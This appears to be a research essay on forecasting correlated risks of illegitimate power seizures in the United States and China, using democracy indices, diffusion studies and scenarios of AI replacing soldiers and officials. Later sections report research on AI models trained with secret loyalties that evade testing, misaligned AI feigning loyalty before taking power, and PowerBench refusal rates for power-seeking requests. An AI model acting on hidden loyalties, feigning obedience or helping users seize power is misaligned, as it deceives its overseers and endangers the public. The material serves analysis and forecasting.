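Researchers can treat a single episode as simultaneous default or as contagion. *Multiple risk factor dependence structures* (2016) cites the joint insolvency of 24 railways as a reason to model simultaneous defaults. Das and colleagues cite what is probably the same event, the collapse of the Penn Central Railway in 1970, as contagion.

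Contagion and hidden shared factors can both cause large losses for a bank with thousands of loans. But contagion after the first event doesn't change the probability of at least one event, whereas a hidden factor that is already part of each national estimate lowers it.

### The mortgage models of 2008

Before 2008, banks pooled thousands of American mortgages and sold the pool in slices. Investors in the safest slice lost money only if a large part of the pool defaulted, so its value depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. The Gaussian copula, which Das and colleagues describe as the industry standard for pricing such products, combines the default probabilities of the individual loans using a single figure for correlation.

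Modellers had relied mainly on evidence from decades when house prices fell in one region while rising in others. From 2006, prices fell across most of the country, and borrowers in distant states defaulted at the same time. Many top-rated slices lost much of their value.

Treating mortgage defaults as independent can greatly understate the risk of loss. In a simplified example, a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and one slice of the pool loses money only if at least 16 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. If instead there is a 10% chance of a nationwide fall in house prices, and each loan's chance of default is 23% with the fall and 3% without it, each loan's overall risk is still 5%, but the slice's chance of a loss is nearly 1 in 10.

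The chance that at least one of the 100 loans defaults falls only slightly, from 99.4% to 95.7%. The running example has the same pattern on a smaller scale. A common shock of 0.05 lowers the probability of at least one event by 3.7 percentage points but nearly triples the probability of both events.

The mortgage models also underestimated the risk of individual loans, because lenders had relaxed their standards and the data came from years of rising prices. Leaving the common shock out of both national estimates would similarly make the total too low. A forecaster who relied on the leading powers' record since 1950 could make this mistake, since no shock they faced in that period was as severe as those between the world wars.

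### What does not carry over to seizures of power

Nobody trades a contract that pays out if someone seizes power in Washington or Beijing. Prediction markets on American politics cover only some of the steps towards a seizure of power. Credit default swaps on government debt are a poor substitute, because a new ruler might keep paying the country's lenders and most governments default for other reasons. A contract on a seizure of power would also need a seller whom the new ruler could not stop from paying.

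There are also few past cases of power concentration. The interwar great powers provide three, and researchers with 495 corporate defaults still disagree about why companies fail together. Ang and Longstaff did not need defaults because they had 139 weeks of credit default swap prices for 22 governments. Forecasters of power concentration have neither such prices nor enough cases, so any estimate of the shared hazard is a judgement.

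People who plan a seizure of power also choose when to act, unlike most borrowers who default. If plotters in both countries waited for a worldwide crisis, when emergency powers are easier to claim, some of the national hazard would become shared. Moving 0.03 of each country's hazard into the common shock, for example, would raise the shared hazard from 0.05 to 0.08. The national probabilities would stay at 10% and 20%, but the probability of a seizure in at least one country would fall from 24.3% to 22%, and the probability of seizures in both would rise from 5.7% to 8%.

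Courts and legislatures can react as well. If they prepared for such a crisis and cut the shared hazard from 0.05 to 0.02, the probability of at least one would also be 22%, but the probability of both would be only 2.8%.

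## Democratic decline since 2010 and its spread across borders

Soldiers have overthrown very few long-established democracies since 1950. Chile in 1973 is the best-known case. In a country like the United States, an elected leader is more likely than the army to undermine democracy, by gradually weakening the courts, the legislature and the press. Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) calls this executive aggrandisement, which the studies of coup contagion do not cover.

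### Forty-four countries in decline

V-Dem counts a country as autocratising when its score on the 0-to-1 Electoral Democracy Index falls by more than 0.1 over a run of yearly declines. In 2025, 44 countries were autocratising, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were democratising. The number of autocratising countries peaked at 50 in 2021, but the drop since then is weak evidence of recovery, partly because Russia and Türkiye left the list after settling into stable autocracy. V-Dem also adds countries to past years once a slow decline has grown large enough to count, so the recent figures may rise.

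Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those are now autocracies. That 54% is a poor guide to the American risk. The list leaves out democracies that have already recovered, and V-Dem reports that countries have reversed about 70% of the declines in the current wave. V-Dem also classes some countries as autocracies even though lawful procedures can still remove the people in control, and these would not count as illegitimate concentrations of power. For example, V-Dem classed Zambia as an autocracy from 2013, but Zambian voters removed their president in 2021.

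### Where the United States and China stand

The United States fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries in one year on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which measures the quality of elections, civil liberties and checks on the executive. Only six one-year falls since 2000 have been larger. They were in five countries, and each came with a coup or self-coup. The earlier figures in the table are from 2023 or 2024.

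| Rating of the United States | Before | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| V-Dem, Liberal Democracy Index | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| V-Dem, Electoral Democracy Index | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| V-Dem, legislative constraints on the executive | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| V-Dem, judicial constraints on the executive | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| V-Dem, freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| V-Dem, civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
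| Freedom House, overall score out of 100 | 84 | 81 |

The last row comes from *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by the Washington research group Freedom House. Freedom House still rates the United States Free, but eNCA's *US earns its lowest-ever score on freedom index* reports that the country's score of 81 is its lowest since the 100-point scale began in 2002. The three-point loss tied for the largest among the 88 countries rated Free.

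Both organisations found that the damage was mainly to the checks on the president. V-Dem's experts judged that Congress was now unlikely to investigate illegal conduct by the executive. Freedom House gave the country two points out of four on whether elected representatives determine policy, citing Congress's inability to do its job and more than 220 executive orders in a year. But it gave full marks to the last presidential and congressional elections and to the opposition's chances of winning power. V-Dem scores most aspects of elections only in election years, so its 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote. The midterm elections of November 2026 will be the first real test of whether elections have weakened too.

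Voters can still remove the people in power, so the weaker checks raise the chance of the event without amounting to one.

China ranks in the lowest tenth of V-Dem's countries and is classed as a closed autocracy, a state without multiparty elections for its leadership. Freedom House rates it Not Free and gave it 9 points out of 100 in its 2025 edition. China's absence from the 44 autocratising countries doesn't show that it is stable. It scores below 0.1 on the Electoral Democracy Index, so its score can't fall by the amount V-Dem requires for the list. The list would not change even if Xi Jinping completed a move from party rule to entrenched personal rule.

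### Expert judgement and countable facts

V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, allowing for differences between them. If experts have grown more pessimistic about democracy, their scores could fall even where nothing has changed. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections. They found little evidence of a global decline over the previous decade. They could not rule out a decline that only expert judgement would detect, but thought the existing evidence did not establish one.

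Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues (2024), most of them V-Dem researchers, replied in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that countable facts leave out much of what modern autocrats do. For example, a leader who frightens newspaper owners into silence may still hold elections on schedule and sometimes lose them.

In a commentary printed with V-Dem's 2026 report, four of the project's five principal investigators defend the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. The report often weights countries by population, so India and the United States drive much of the trend. When each country counts equally, the average Liberal Democracy score fell only from 0.374 to 0.372 in 2025. In 175 of 179 countries, the change was not statistically significant. The four still describe the American decline as the largest in a single year in the country's history.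 *US downgraded in democracy index as press freedom concerns grow* (Stelter, 2026) reports that right-wing critics call V-Dem "Soros-funded". George Soros's foundation is one of many funders, alongside the World Bank and the European Commission.

The dispute matters less for the United States than for the world as a whole, because many of the relevant events of 2025 can be counted. They include a record 43-day government shutdown, hundreds of lawsuits over presidential power and the dismissal of inspectors general at about 17 agencies. These counts don't establish how much closer the events bring the country to a president whom nobody can remove.

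### Do changes of regime spread?

Democracies cluster geographically. Gleditsch and Ward (2006), in *Diffusion and the International Context of Democratization*, calculated that since 1815 a country has had about a 75% chance of being a democracy if most of its neighbours were, and about 14% if most were not. Neighbours also share histories, trade and recessions, so the influence of one country on another accounts for only a small part of this gap.

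Brinks and Coppedge (2006), in *Diffusion Is No Illusion*, tried to isolate the influence of other countries on a country's level of democracy. They used Freedom House scores for the whole world from 1972 to 1996 and controlled for national income, region and other known causes of regime change. Countries tended to move towards the average level of democracy among bordering states, whether that meant becoming more or less democratic. They also tended to follow the global trend, and those within the American sphere of influence became more democratic.

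*The Democratic Domino Theory* (Leeson and Dean, 2009) used data on more than 130 countries from 1850 to 2000 and estimated that a country takes on about 11% of the average change in democracy among its neighbours. The American score on the Electoral Democracy Index fell by 0.10 in 2025. If the 11% estimate applied to that index, a country whose only neighbour was the United States would lose about 0.011, roughly a tenth of the decline V-Dem requires to classify a country as autocratising. If one of a country's five neighbours fell by 0.10 and the others did not change, the country would lose about 0.002.

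Houle, Kayser and Xiang (2016), in *Diffusion or Confusion?*, studied 125 autocracies between 1875 and 2014 and separated the collapse of a regime from the choice of what replaces it, two steps that earlier work had merged. Economic crises, which often strike several neighbours together, explained the collapses. Democracy abroad affected only the second step, making it more likely that a democracy would replace the fallen dictatorship. For China, this suggests that democracy abroad would do little to bring down the party-state but might shape what followed.

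Similarity between regimes may also be a better measure of closeness than distance. *Rethinking Democratic Diffusion* (Goldring and Greitens, 2020) found that the breakdown of dictatorships spread between regimes of the same type, and that similarity predicted this better than geography did. A method that protesters use to beat one kind of regime also works against others like it. The United States and China are far apart by this measure too.

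Most of this research concerns countries becoming more democratic, and fewer studies examine influence toward autocracy. *Ties to the Rest* (Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz, 2017) found that autocracies with stronger links to other autocracies lasted longer. Those regimes were already autocratic, so the finding leaves open whether an elected leader's power grab in one democracy encourages another elsewhere. An average effect of 11% also does not rule out a much larger effect from one very influential country.

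### Copied laws, friendly governments and missing penalties

The clearest case of copying is Poland's imitation of Hungary. In 2011, Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, which let the government replace many of them at once. That year Jarosław Kaczyński, then Poland's opposition leader, promised that one day there would be a Budapest in Warsaw. After his party won power, it cut the retirement age for Poland's Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65. Kim Lane Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018) describes this method, in which elected leaders dismantle checks on their power through laws that each look ordinary.

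Governments have used American law as cover for such copying. Russia used its 2012 law on "foreign agents" against independent organisations and defended it by pointing to an American statute of 1938. Georgia's government defended a similar law the same way in 2025. Influence has also reached the United States. Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, the conservative think tank behind the Project 2025 programme for Trump's second term, has praised Hungary as a model. But the programme's central legal idea, that the president alone controls the executive branch, is an American doctrine much older than Hungary's democratic decline, so admiration for Hungary may have contributed little to the programme.

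According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Freedom House's Annual Report Shows the Dire State of Democracy Worldwide*, autocratic states also work together directly to undermine democracy, and their cooperation is now more than ad hoc. Democracy Without Borders, summarising the same Freedom House report, says these states act against civil society groups and election monitors, while the United States and European Union countries have turned away from aid for political rights. In early 2025, the Trump administration ended more than 90% of the contracts of USAID, the American foreign aid agency.

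Outside pressure matters most to weak states that depend on the West. Levitsky and Way (2010) compared 35 regimes in *Competitive Authoritarianism* and found that close ties to the West usually brought democratisation, and that where ties were loose, much depended on how vulnerable the government was to Western pressure. The governments of the United States and China are among the least vulnerable to outside pressure. If other countries stopped penalising seizures of power, the risk of one would rise much more in Benin than in the United States or China.

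The American example may still have lost some of its appeal. Most Americans think their democracy used to be a good example for other countries but has not been in recent years, according to *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (Wike, 2026). These are Americans' views, so they show little about how Chinese officials or citizens see American democracy.

### Sales of surveillance technology

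A state can strengthen rulers in another country by exporting technology to them. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected data on international deals for facial recognition and other advanced technology. Chinese companies had made about 200 export deals for facial recognition, and American companies about 130. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the Chinese systems, and they bought more in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases coincided with a decline in the quality of their institutions. Neither American AI exports nor China's exports of other advanced technologies were skewed toward these governments.

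The timing does not prove that the cameras caused the decline, because a government planning a crackdown might buy cameras and weaken the courts in the same year. Better evidence that the technology works comes from inside China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and the same co-authors found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

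Chinese exports of surveillance technology are unlikely to lead to an American power grab. A 2018 law bars federal agencies from buying equipment from Hikvision and Dahua, China's largest camera makers, and an American president who wanted such tools could buy them from American companies. American exports to China have mattered more. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that American companies had played a large part in designing and building China's police surveillance. Since those systems are already in place, an estimate of China's present risk should include them.

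### Are the United States and China connected?

None of these channels strongly connects the United States and China. Executive aggrandisement works by capturing courts, elections and a free press, which constrain an American president but not a Chinese leader. Xi's main tools, party discipline and control over every senior appointment, depend on a ruling party with no rivals.

Similar events in the United States and China can occur without imitation. V-Dem reports that the Trump administration removed senior Pentagon officials who were not personally loyal to the president, and Xi has removed most of his top generals. Each purge has an obvious domestic cause, since any leader who distrusts his generals has reason to replace them. After China abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, Trump joked to donors that the United States might give that "a shot" someday. Doing so would require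 amending the Constitution or openly defying its presidential term limit.

V-Dem added Britain to its list of autocratising countries in its 2026 report, mainly because of a fall in freedom of expression. Britain and the United States share a language, an alliance and many political networks, so a forecaster who counts Britain among the leading AI states has more reason to allow for influence among those states.

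### A shared trend in two national estimates

A worldwide trend can raise the risk in both countries without either influencing the other. Suppose that falling support for democracy and weaker international norms raised both hazards by a fifth. The American probability would rise from 10% to 11.9%, the Chinese probability from 20% to 23.5%, and the chance of at least one event from 28% to 32.6%. If forecasters know the size of the trend, they can still use the independence formula with the two higher figures. But forecasters who knew about the decline when they made the original estimates in 2026 have already included it, so adding it again would count it twice.

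Uncertainty about the trend does create a small correlation. Suppose the trend is equally likely to continue, which would put the risks at 14% and 24%, or to fade, which would put them at 6% and 16%. The averages are still 10% and 20%. The chance of at least one event is 34.6% if the trend continues and 21% if it fades, which averages 27.8%, or 0.2 points below the 28% for independent risks.

### A decline without a date

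V-Dem can date the start of a slow decline only in hindsight. It added Croatia and Cambodia to its list of autocratising countries in the 2026 report, but now traces Croatia's decline to 2013 and Cambodia's to 2016. V-Dem's principal investigators call such starting and ending points largely arbitrary. The American decline is easier to date because so much of it happened in a single year.

It is even harder to date the point at which a leader can no longer be lawfully removed, because the only sure test is to try. Zambia's voters tried in 2021 and succeeded. The United States has a scheduled test at each presidential election, but China has nothing comparable.

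Some events inside the window will come to light only after it closes. If both hazards were constant over ten years and observers needed three years to recognise an event, the probability that they had recognised one by the end of the window would be only 20.5%, even though the probability that one had occurred would be 28%. A forecaster who scored the estimate at the ten-year mark would wrongly conclude that it had been too high.

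Second, a country in decline can influence another before either has had an event. Unlike contagion after a first event, this changes the chance that at least one event occurs. If American decline short of an event raised China's hazard by a tenth from the start of the window, the chance of at least one event would rise from 28% to 29.6%. Nothing in the diffusion studies suggests an effect that large between two distant countries with different regimes.

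Third, the choice of definition moves both national estimates in the same direction. Suppose a strict definition gives the United States 5% and China 10%, while a loose one gives 15% and 30%. The chance of at least one event is then 14.5% under the strict definition and 40.5% under the loose one. The average of the two is 27.5%, close to the familiar 28%, but it mixes answers to two different questions. A forecaster would do better to publish both figures, each with its definition and the date when someone will check the outcome.

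## The same AI systems arriving in several states at once

Copied laws and exported cameras connect the United States and China only weakly. AI could link their risks more closely, even if neither country influences the other. If AI can do the work of soldiers and officials in one country, it can probably do so in the other, so a forecaster who misjudges the technology will be wrong about both in the same direction. This link depends on both countries getting such systems around the same time.

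### How long one country's lead lasts

In 2025, Forethought cited estimates from the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. Groups with fewer resources could therefore often match a frontier system one or two years later. A country that steals a finished model could catch up sooner.

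Davidson told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that American controls on chip exports made it plausible that China would be quite far behind. More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap, at least among models that outsiders can use. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI models respond to people seeking power, tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on graduate-level science and general knowledge. The two countries' models averaged 58.2 and 60.4 out of 100. But the study included only models whose step-by-step reasoning the researchers could switch off, so it does not compare each country's best system at full strength.

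Comparisons of public models also leave out systems that companies have not released publicly. Forethought notes that Anthropic had developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet by March 2024 but did not release it until June. In 2026 Anthropic at first limited Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to its own staff, a few customers and partners using it for defence. A government with access to such a system could be further ahead of its rival than public models suggest.

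A short lead could also become a large advantage. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. A rival four months behind would then face systems several years more advanced than its own. It could make the same progress once it automated its own research, unless the leader used those four months to stop it. Forethought lists ways a leader might do so, such as buying up the best chips or sabotaging the rival's training runs.

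The United States and China may not acquire every capability in the same order. Davidson said on the Future of Life Institute Podcast that the United States leads in AI for cognitive work but that China is quite far ahead in physical robots. AI that could replace officials might therefore arrive first in the United States, and robots that could replace soldiers might arrive first in China.

### One unknown fact behind both risks

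Suppose there is a 25% chance that AI becomes able to replace soldiers and officials during the window. If it does, the risk of an illegitimate power concentration is 34% in the United States and 65% in China. If it does not, the risks are 2% and 5%. The 2% matches Davidson's guess for ordinary American politics, and the other figures are illustrations chosen to keep the overall national probabilities at 10% and 20%. The example also assumes that, in either case, the two countries' events are independent.

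| Can AI replace soldiers and officials? | Probability | United States | China | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25% | 34% | 65% | 22.1% | 76.9% |
| No | 75% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% | 6.9% |
| Average | | 10% | 20% | 5.6% | 24.4% |

The independence formula gives 28% for at least one event, which is 3.6 points too high, and 2% for both, which is just over a third of the correct value.

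This example works like the one with calm and shock periods, but here forecasters can get evidence about the unknown before anyone seizes power. If military exercises showed that AI units could operate without human soldiers, and a ministry ran for a year with almost no staff, a forecaster could raise the estimate most of the way from 24.4% to 76.9%. Repeated failures would lower it towards 6.9%.

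A seizure of power in one state would be evidence that AI can replace soldiers and officials. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that AI has this ability, and that the risk of a seizure in China is 65% if it does and 20% overall. If the forecaster then learns only that a seizure happened in China, the chance that AI has this ability rises from 25% to about 81% (0.25 × 0.65 / 0.20). The forecaster should therefore raise the American probability for the whole window from 10% to 28%, even if nobody in Washington has reacted to the news.

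If the same AI systems led to seizures of power in several states, the pattern would look like contagion to an observer. Shared uncertainty about AI lowers the chance of at least one seizure for given national probabilities, whereas contagion after the first seizure leaves that chance unchanged. A forecaster estimating how much a seizure in Beijing would change the probability of one in Washington should therefore separate the change that comes from learning about AI from the change that comes from expecting Americans to react.

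### Why a shared unknown lowers the total

The two countries' risks are high together or low together, which makes it more likely that both suffer the event. Write q for the chance that AI can replace soldiers and officials. If it can, the American risk is higher by 0.34 − 0.02 = 0.32, and the Chinese risk by 0.65 − 0.05 = 0.60. The probability of both events exceeds the independent figure by

q × (1 − q) × 0.32 × 0.60 = 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.192 = 0.036

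The both probability is therefore 2% + 3.6% = 5.6%. The at-least-one probability falls by the same 3.6 points, from 28% to 24.4%.

Jensen's inequality gives a more general reason. For a curve that bends upwards, the average of the curve's values is at least as high as its value at the average. Take n states with equal risks, and let x be each state's chance of escaping the event once the unknown fact is settled. All of them escape with probability xⁿ, which bends upwards when there are two or more states. The independence formula raises the average x to the power n, so it gives a lower chance that all escape than averaging xⁿ over the possible answers does. It therefore overstates the chance that at least one state does not escape.

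In the earlier example with equal risks, the states all had either an 80% or a 100% chance of escaping. The chance that two states both escape is therefore the average of 0.64 and 1, or 0.82, whereas using the average chance of 90% for each state gives only 0.81. The curve bends more sharply with more states, so the gap grew from one point with two states to more than seven with five.

When the states' risks differ, the conclusion holds for two states only if the unknown moves their risks in the same direction. Suppose AI made a seizure of power easier in the United States but helped the Chinese party leadership collectively monitor its own members, so that no single leader or faction could take over. China's risk might then be 5% if AI had the ability and 25% if it did not, which still averages 20%. The at-least-one probability would be 29.2%, slightly above the figure for independent risks.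 Forethought's argument makes this scenario unlikely, because a leader could replace the colleagues who now constrain him with obedient AI systems.

Averaging hazards instead of probabilities causes a different error. In the example, the two countries' cumulative hazards add up to 1.47 if AI can replace soldiers and officials and to 0.07 if it can't. The weighted average is 0.42, which gives a total probability of 1 − exp(−0.42) = 34.3%, almost ten points above the correct 24.4%. Because 1 − exp(−H) is concave, Jensen's inequality implies that this shortcut never understates the total.

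### Partial replacement and late arrival

It is a simplification to treat AI's ability to replace people as a yes-or-no fact, though Davidson gives a reason for doing so. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he described a phase shift once AI can fully replace people in government and the armed forces. Until then, a leader must still persuade the people who work alongside the AI. But he also told AXRP that robot soldiers replacing human ones one for one was a simplification, since a future army would combine many kinds of specialised systems.

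An intermediate outcome weakens the link between the two states' risks. Suppose there is a 15% chance of full replacement, with risks of 34% in one state and 65% in the other. There is also a 20% chance of partial replacement, with risks of 18% and 35%, and a 65% chance of neither, with risks of 2% and 5%. The overall probability of illegitimate power concentration is still 10% in the first state and 20% in the second, but the probability is 25.4% for at least one state and 4.6% for both. The correction for dependence falls from 3.6 points to 2.6.

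The effect of a delay between the two countries depends on how long it is relative to the time left in the window. Suppose the window is ten years long and the technology, if it works at all, reaches the United States after five. China's hazard jumps when the technology reaches China. With no delay, China's risk if the technology works is the 65% used above.

| China's delay after the United States | China's national probability | Both | At least one | Independence formula |
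|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.6% | 24.4% | 28% |
| Six months | 19.1% | 5.3% | 23.8% | 27.2% |
| Three years | 12.8% | 3.2% | 19.7% | 21.5% |
| Five years or more | 5% | 0.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |

A six-month delay in the technology reaching China barely changes anything. A three-year delay lowers both China's risk and the overlap between the two risks. If the technology arrives in China only after the window closes, the shared unknown affects only the American risk and the independence formula becomes exact. The delay therefore matters much more to a forecaster using a five-year window than to one using Davidson's 30 years, who could mostly ignore it.

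The table assumes that the United States gets the technology first and doesn't use the delay to stop China from getting it. Keeping China from building comparable systems would lower the risk of an AI-enabled seizure of power there, but it would also give the United States the extreme dominance that makes a seizure in Washington so dangerous for everyone else.

The chance that AI can replace soldiers and officials adds more uncertainty than the delay does. The next table varies only that chance, holding the risks at 34% and 65%, or 2% and 5%.

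| Chance that AI can replace soldiers and officials | United States | China | At least one | Independence formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2% | 11% | 13.9% | 15.6% |
| 25% | 10% | 20% | 24.4% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% | 35% | 41.9% | 46.7% |
| 75% | 26% | 50% | 59.4% | 63% |

Raising the chance from 25% to 50% adds 17.5 percentage points to the probability of illegitimate power concentration in at least one of the two countries. Treating the risks as independent adds at most 4.8 points in these examples. Evidence about what AI can do therefore helps a forecaster more than a better estimate of how the two countries' risks are linked.

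### How models respond to people seeking power

The risks in different states could also be linked if AI models from different developers tend to fail in the same way. PowerBench tests one possible failure, helping a user take power from someone else. Martorell and colleagues wrote 576 requests in which a user asks for help shifting power, in settings such as work, markets, government and fiction. In some, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In others, another party loses power but the user gains none, or the user takes power from someone else. A further 192 requests shift no power but are of a kind that models often refuse.

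The average refusal rate across the 24 models was 3.1% when the user gained power and nobody lost any, 14.5% when another party lost power and the user gained none, and 23.6% when the user took power from someone else. All 24 models had the same ordering. When users tried to take power, the refusal rate rose from 13.8% if the target was an individual to 41.3% if it was a society.

Chinese models refused somewhat more often than American models, but the difference was not statistically significant, and 12 models from each country are too few to rule out a real one. Models from both countries showed a similar small bias. They were more willing to help foreigners take power from American targets than to help Americans take power from foreigners. Swapping the American and Chinese sides in a request changed average refusal rates by at most 1.7 percentage points.

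Some quirks differed between models. Each model refused more often in some languages than in others, but which languages varied by model, so the effects largely cancelled out. Average refusal rates also ranged from about 1% to 35% across models.

This variety makes refusals a weaker safeguard. Suppose a user sends the same request to three models, each with a 23.6% chance of refusing it. The chance that all three refuse is only 1.3% if their refusals are independent, but 23.6% if they always refuse the same requests. Shared behaviour makes refusals a more reliable barrier when the models are cautious, but it leaves the same gap everywhere when they are permissive. PowerBench's average rates do not show how often different models refuse the same request.

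The results are only loosely connected to seizures of state power, because many of the requests concerned ordinary matters such as a promotion or a business licence. The researchers sent each request only once, with reasoning switched off, and an AI judge decided what counted as a refusal. On a sample of 60 answers, the judge agreed with the majority of human reviewers 88% of the time. A president or company head would also have little need to get past a public model's refusals. Forethought points out that AI companies already keep internal versions trained not to refuse, and an executive might demand unmonitored access to one.

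PowerBench therefore supports the limited conclusion that publicly available models from the two countries respond to power-seeking users in broadly similar ways. So a forecaster has little reason to assign either country a lower risk on the grounds that its models are more cautious.

### One supplier for several states

The United States and China have their own AI developers, but smaller leading states may depend on foreign ones. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that AI development has the features of a natural monopoly, because building a system costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. If several governments and armies ran on one company's AI, anyone who secretly controlled that AI could threaten all of them.

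Proofs of concept for such secret loyalties already exist, though they fall far short of an AI that can plan a coup. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 paper for the ICML machine-learning conference, reports that researchers can train openly available models to have secret loyalties that tests of the models' answers fail to detect. It also reports that one widely deployed model systematically consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions.

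Davidson described on the Future of Life Institute Podcast how a supplier country could use such dependence. If the United States were far ahead in AI, it might sell India systems secretly loyal to American interests, or give chosen Indian politicians exclusive access to superintelligent AI to help them gain power. In either case, the group gaining control in India would owe its position to a foreign government.

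A compromised supplier is a common shock. In the five-state list, with the United States at 10%, China at 20% and three smaller states at 5% each, independence gives a 38.3% chance of at least one event. Suppose that a compromised American supplier accounts for a cumulative hazard of 0.03 in the United States and in each of the smaller states, and that it would cause the event in all four at once. Counting that hazard once instead of four times lowers the chance of at least one event to 32.5%, but it raises the chance of an event in all four from about 1 in 80,000 under independence to about 3%.

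Britain or France could remove this link by building its own AI, but an executive or official at home could then misuse that system. Davidson welcomed British plans to build more computing capacity because other countries with their own chips and models would be harder to dominate if someone seized power in the United States. Domestic AI could therefore do more to limit the consequences of an American seizure than to lower the chance that one happens in any country.

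Governments can also protect themselves by using more than one supplier, though how much this helps depends on whether the suppliers' systems share the same faults. On AXRP, Davidson suggested that one company's AI might control a military robot while another company's AI could shut it down. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of a hidden fault. If the faults are independent, the chance that both systems are faulty is 0.25%. If the systems always share the same faults, the chance is still 5%, and the second system provides no protection.

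### Misaligned AI and secret loyalties

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that misalignment could affect every company at once, because the difficulty of preventing it depends on the technology rather than the company. All companies will fail if the problem is very hard and succeed if it is easy. One company might succeed while others fail only if the difficulty is intermediate.

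Secret loyalties should vary more from company to company. They exist only where a particular person has managed to install them, and according to the essay, one person is unlikely to be able to do this at every leading company. Davidson said on AXRP that a secret loyalty in one company's system is no strong reason to suspect that another company's system is also secretly loyal and colluding with it. An American chief executive's control over his own company's AI would therefore reveal little about whom a Chinese company's AI obeys.

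Davidson's argument has exceptions. A government could place agents inside several companies, and Forethought expects major rivals to have insiders in each other's top AI projects. A leading company with strong hacking abilities might make its competitors' models secretly loyal to itself. According to the essay, a second company also provides no check if the first is so far ahead that nobody else can test its systems, and such a lead is more likely than not because AI could progress so quickly.

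The companies also share a technical unknown, whether anyone can detect a well-hidden loyalty. Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody can, in which case each company's chief executive has a 10% chance of installing one, and that no executive succeeds if testers can detect them. Each company then starts with a 3% chance of having a secretly loyal system. News that one company had hidden a loyalty for years would raise the estimate for another company to 10%, more than three times as high. There would still be a 90% chance that the other company's system had no hidden loyalty, so Davidson's argument holds in a weaker form.

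Misalignment affects this risk less directly, because an AI that seized power for itself would not be a person or small group gaining control of a state. Forethought points out that people might still attempt a coup with AI that was only pretending to be loyal to them, and might hold power for a time before the AI took it. But if several companies' systems were found to be misaligned, plotters in both countries would have reason to doubt their own, which could deter them. On AXRP, the host Daniel Filan argued that a company head who saw even a 5% chance that his AI had its own secret goals might decide not to risk a coup. Davidson agreed that such worries would give plotters pause, but said he expected companies to deploy their AI widely without worrying much about misalignment.

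## The AI rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China each run their AI programmes partly according to what they expect the other to do. This strategic interdependence can change the risk of illegitimate power concentration in both countries while both governments are still intact.

Rivalry between the United States and China can affect the risk of an illegitimate seizure of power both before and after the first one occurs. Before any seizure, a race to build the strongest AI could raise the risk in both countries through secrecy, central control and emergency powers, while fear of foreign interference could lower it through tighter security and closer oversight. After a seizure in one country, the new ruler might use an AI lead to shut the other country out, or the other government might centralise power in response. Racing and security measures can therefore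 change the probability that at least one of the two states is seized. The responses to a first seizure can change only the probability that both are.

### How a race could make a seizure of power easier

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to reach human-level general AI first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine a race for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept the main premise of those who want to race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that the few people in control of a system that could overpower foreign armies, whether in a company, a state project or the security services, would have the same advantage over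 their own country, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. A race increases this risk because the project would have to be fast, secret and closed to public debate, which leaves little room for oversight.

Katzke and Futerman say that AI would give a country a decisive military advantage only if the technology improved suddenly and could defeat nuclear deterrents. A group seizing power at home would need a much smaller advantage, because its opponents are courts, officials and unarmed citizens. A race could therefore raise the risk of a domestic power grab even if no country gained a decisive advantage abroad.

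On the AXRP podcast, Davidson described a route to a coup that needs no national AI project. Tension with China leads the United States to rush AI into its armed forces and serves as the excuse for skipping safeguards. The president insists that the AI obey him as commander-in-chief. Critics object that this would let him stage a coup, but he has enough supporters to push the plan through.

A race could also lead to war, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate. Wars bring emergency powers, such as those in Japan's mobilisation law of 1938, although Britain and the United States kept accountable government throughout the Second World War. In China, a war could raise the risk of illegitimate power concentration. Victory might leave the leader with no colleagues able to remove him, and defeat might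 prompt a group of officers to remove him outside the party's procedures.

Davidson is less hostile to a central project than Katzke and Futerman are. He said on AXRP that a project designed to guard against coups could make the United States safer than it is now, because present checks are so weak, though he would still prefer several companies under careful regulation. His view is compatible with theirs, since a race leaves no time for the careful design he has in mind. A forecaster who expects a central project should therefore consider how rushed it will be before raising the hazard estimate for the United States.

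### How fear of the rival could make one harder

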